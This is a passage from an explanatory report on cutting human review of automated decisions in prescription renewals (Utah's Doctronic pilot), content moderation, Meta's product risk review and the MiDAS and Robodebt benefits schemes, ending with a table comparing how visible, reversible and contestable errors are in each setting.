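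After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the state thought harm to typical users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

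All these results come from phase one, in which a doctor approved every renewal, so they don't yet show what happens without that review. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after launch.

Eleven of the medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. They had learned of it only after it was live, and warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. State officials refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answers a concern about phase one, but the board was also concerned about what would follow. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

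Another objection is that a company can change its system after the careful reviews end. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes a commentary in which the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", where later changes get less scrutiny than the original product. Doctronic has already said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many referrals unnecessary. If it did so after phase one, the doctors' earlier agreement with the AI would only partly apply to the changed system.

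Mello also finds the contract unclear about who is responsible if a patient is injured. The state says that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, that patients keep the right to sue, and that companies must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. However, in the original agreement, the licensing authority promised not to discipline that physician simply for being the named prescriber. In phase three, most prescriptions would carry the name of a physician who had not seen the case.

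Utah has continued to expand the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. The programme now includes Nolla Health, whose system may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams. That goes further than renewing a drug a doctor already chose, although a mistake about acne is usually less serious than one about a blood thinner.

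### Content moderation and product risk review

Large platforms had already automated most removals of rule-breaking content when they began their recent cuts to moderation staff. In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred trust and safety jobs in the UK at risk, and said its automated systems took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. TikTok also planned to move some of the work to other European offices and outside contractors, so not all of it was going to AI. Staff in Berlin, where about 150 moderation jobs were at risk, went on strike. Unions argued that the AI replacements were not ready.

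TikTok's 85% measures how much of the work software does, not how many removals were wrong or how much harmful content stayed online.

Meta has published some data of this kind, but they concern a change of policy and don't isolate the effect of having fewer human moderators. In January 2025 it estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. It stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations, relying on user reports instead, and required its systems to be more confident before removing a post. By the end of March, Meta reported, enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by about half. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose to about 0.09%. Meta had accepted slightly more missed violations in return for far fewer mistaken removals.

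When the pandemic sent many of YouTube's human reviewers home in 2020, the company let software remove more videos without waiting for them. Removals nearly doubled, from about 6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals also doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half. Fewer than 3% of the removals led to an appeal, so we can't conclude that half of all removals were wrong, but the software was clearly removing many videos that human reviewers would have left up. YouTube later gave more of the decisions back to people.

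Before Meta launches a new feature, product risk reviewers assess whether it could violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported, from internal documents, that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Human evaluators had previously done nearly all of them. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of risks to address. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new and complex issues, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated processes had taken over much of the routine work.

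Appeals can't expose mistakes here as they did at YouTube. Users don't know a review took place, and the harm may appear months after launch, with several possible causes. Even experts may disagree about whether a reviewer should have foreseen it. The reviewer's judgement also depends on the product team's answers to the questionnaire, and a team is unlikely to mention a risk it hasn't thought of.

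### Public benefits: MiDAS and Robodebt

The two best-known failures in public benefits were older programs that did not use language models. Both applied simple rules to mismatched records and treated a person's failure to respond as evidence against them.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Staff had previously investigated suspicious claims and decided whether the claimant had lied. MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent a questionnaire when the two differed. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud with no person involved. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take what was owed from wages and tax refunds.

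The agency later reviewed its own decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

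The error rate was 44% when a person had some part in the decision, about half the rate when no one did. This doesn't show that human involvement caused the difference, because the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start. With an error rate that high, human involvement was also not much of a safeguard. "Some human involvement" can mean anything from a real investigation to processing a file that the software had already marked as fraud.

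The errors lasted almost two years, largely because the people who could have exposed them did not know about them. MiDAS reviewed old claims and sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they went back to work. Many learned of the charge only when the state took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had passed. An innocent person who never replied looked the same to the agency as a guilty one, and the penalties looked like recovered money. The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after claimants sued in federal court. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate case.

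Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a much larger scale between 2015 and 2019. Government staff had previously checked about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year and could ask employers for payslips. By late 2016, the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The letters told people that their income did not match tax records. People then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

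If they could not, the system divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would calculate with an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, and could produce a debt that did not exist.

The government had received legal advice in 2014 that using averages this way might be unlawful, according to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish them, so the scheme continued for everyone else. It ended only after a Federal Court case in 2019. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found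 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

More careful checking of each debt might not have helped, because the arithmetic was usually right and the fault was in the rule. A human or AI reviewer who checked only whether the system had followed the rule would have approved almost every debt. Someone had to be able to question the rule itself. Some officials and tribunal members did, but they could not stop the scheme.

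### Comparing the cases

| Setting | How soon errors become visible | Whether they can be reversed | Whether there is a correct answer to check against | Whether the affected person can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Up to two years for a missed cancer | Often not fully | Yes, from biopsies and later diagnoses | Hardly, because she doesn't know about the miss |
| Prescription renewals | Hours for a bad reaction, months or years for outdated treatment | Often, by changing the drug, but some harm lasts | Partly, since doctors disagree | Yes, by asking for a doctor |
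| Content moderation | Quickly for a removed post, often never for a missed one | A platform can restore a post, but can't undo abuse that someone has already seen | Partly, since rules need interpretation | Yes, against a removal |
| Product risk review | Months after launch, if at all | Meta can withdraw a feature, but can't recover leaked data | Rarely | No |
| Public benefits | At once for the person who loses money, but years for the agency | The state can refund money, but not all the harm | Usually, from payslips and the law | Yes, but many people learned too late |

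Breast screening does badly on two of these features, since errors appear slowly and patients can't contest them. Reducing human review still worked well there, because researchers could find out which women had cancer and had planned from the start to follow them for long enough to do so. Being able to check decisions helps only if someone is required to do it. The benefits agencies could have used payslips to find many of their errors within days, but they put the burden of finding them on the people they accused.

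How far a mistake can be reversed depends on how quickly it is corrected. YouTube could restore a video after a successful appeal, and the uploader lost only some views. But refunding a false debt several years later does not undo its effects. Two young men killed themselves after receiving Robodebt demands, and their mothers gave evidence to the royal commission.

A right to appeal, like the right to a human decision in EU law, protects people only if they know about the decision and have time to respond. Appeals also reveal only the mistakes people have reason to complain about. Someone whose video disappears will object, but a patient who gets an unsafe prescription renewal has what they asked for, and a woman whose mammogram is read as clear has no reason to request another reading. Medical organisations therefore have to look for their own errors. MASAI did this by following every woman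 for interval cancers. In the last phase of its programme, Utah would rely largely on doctors checking 5–10% of renewals, using information the AI collected.
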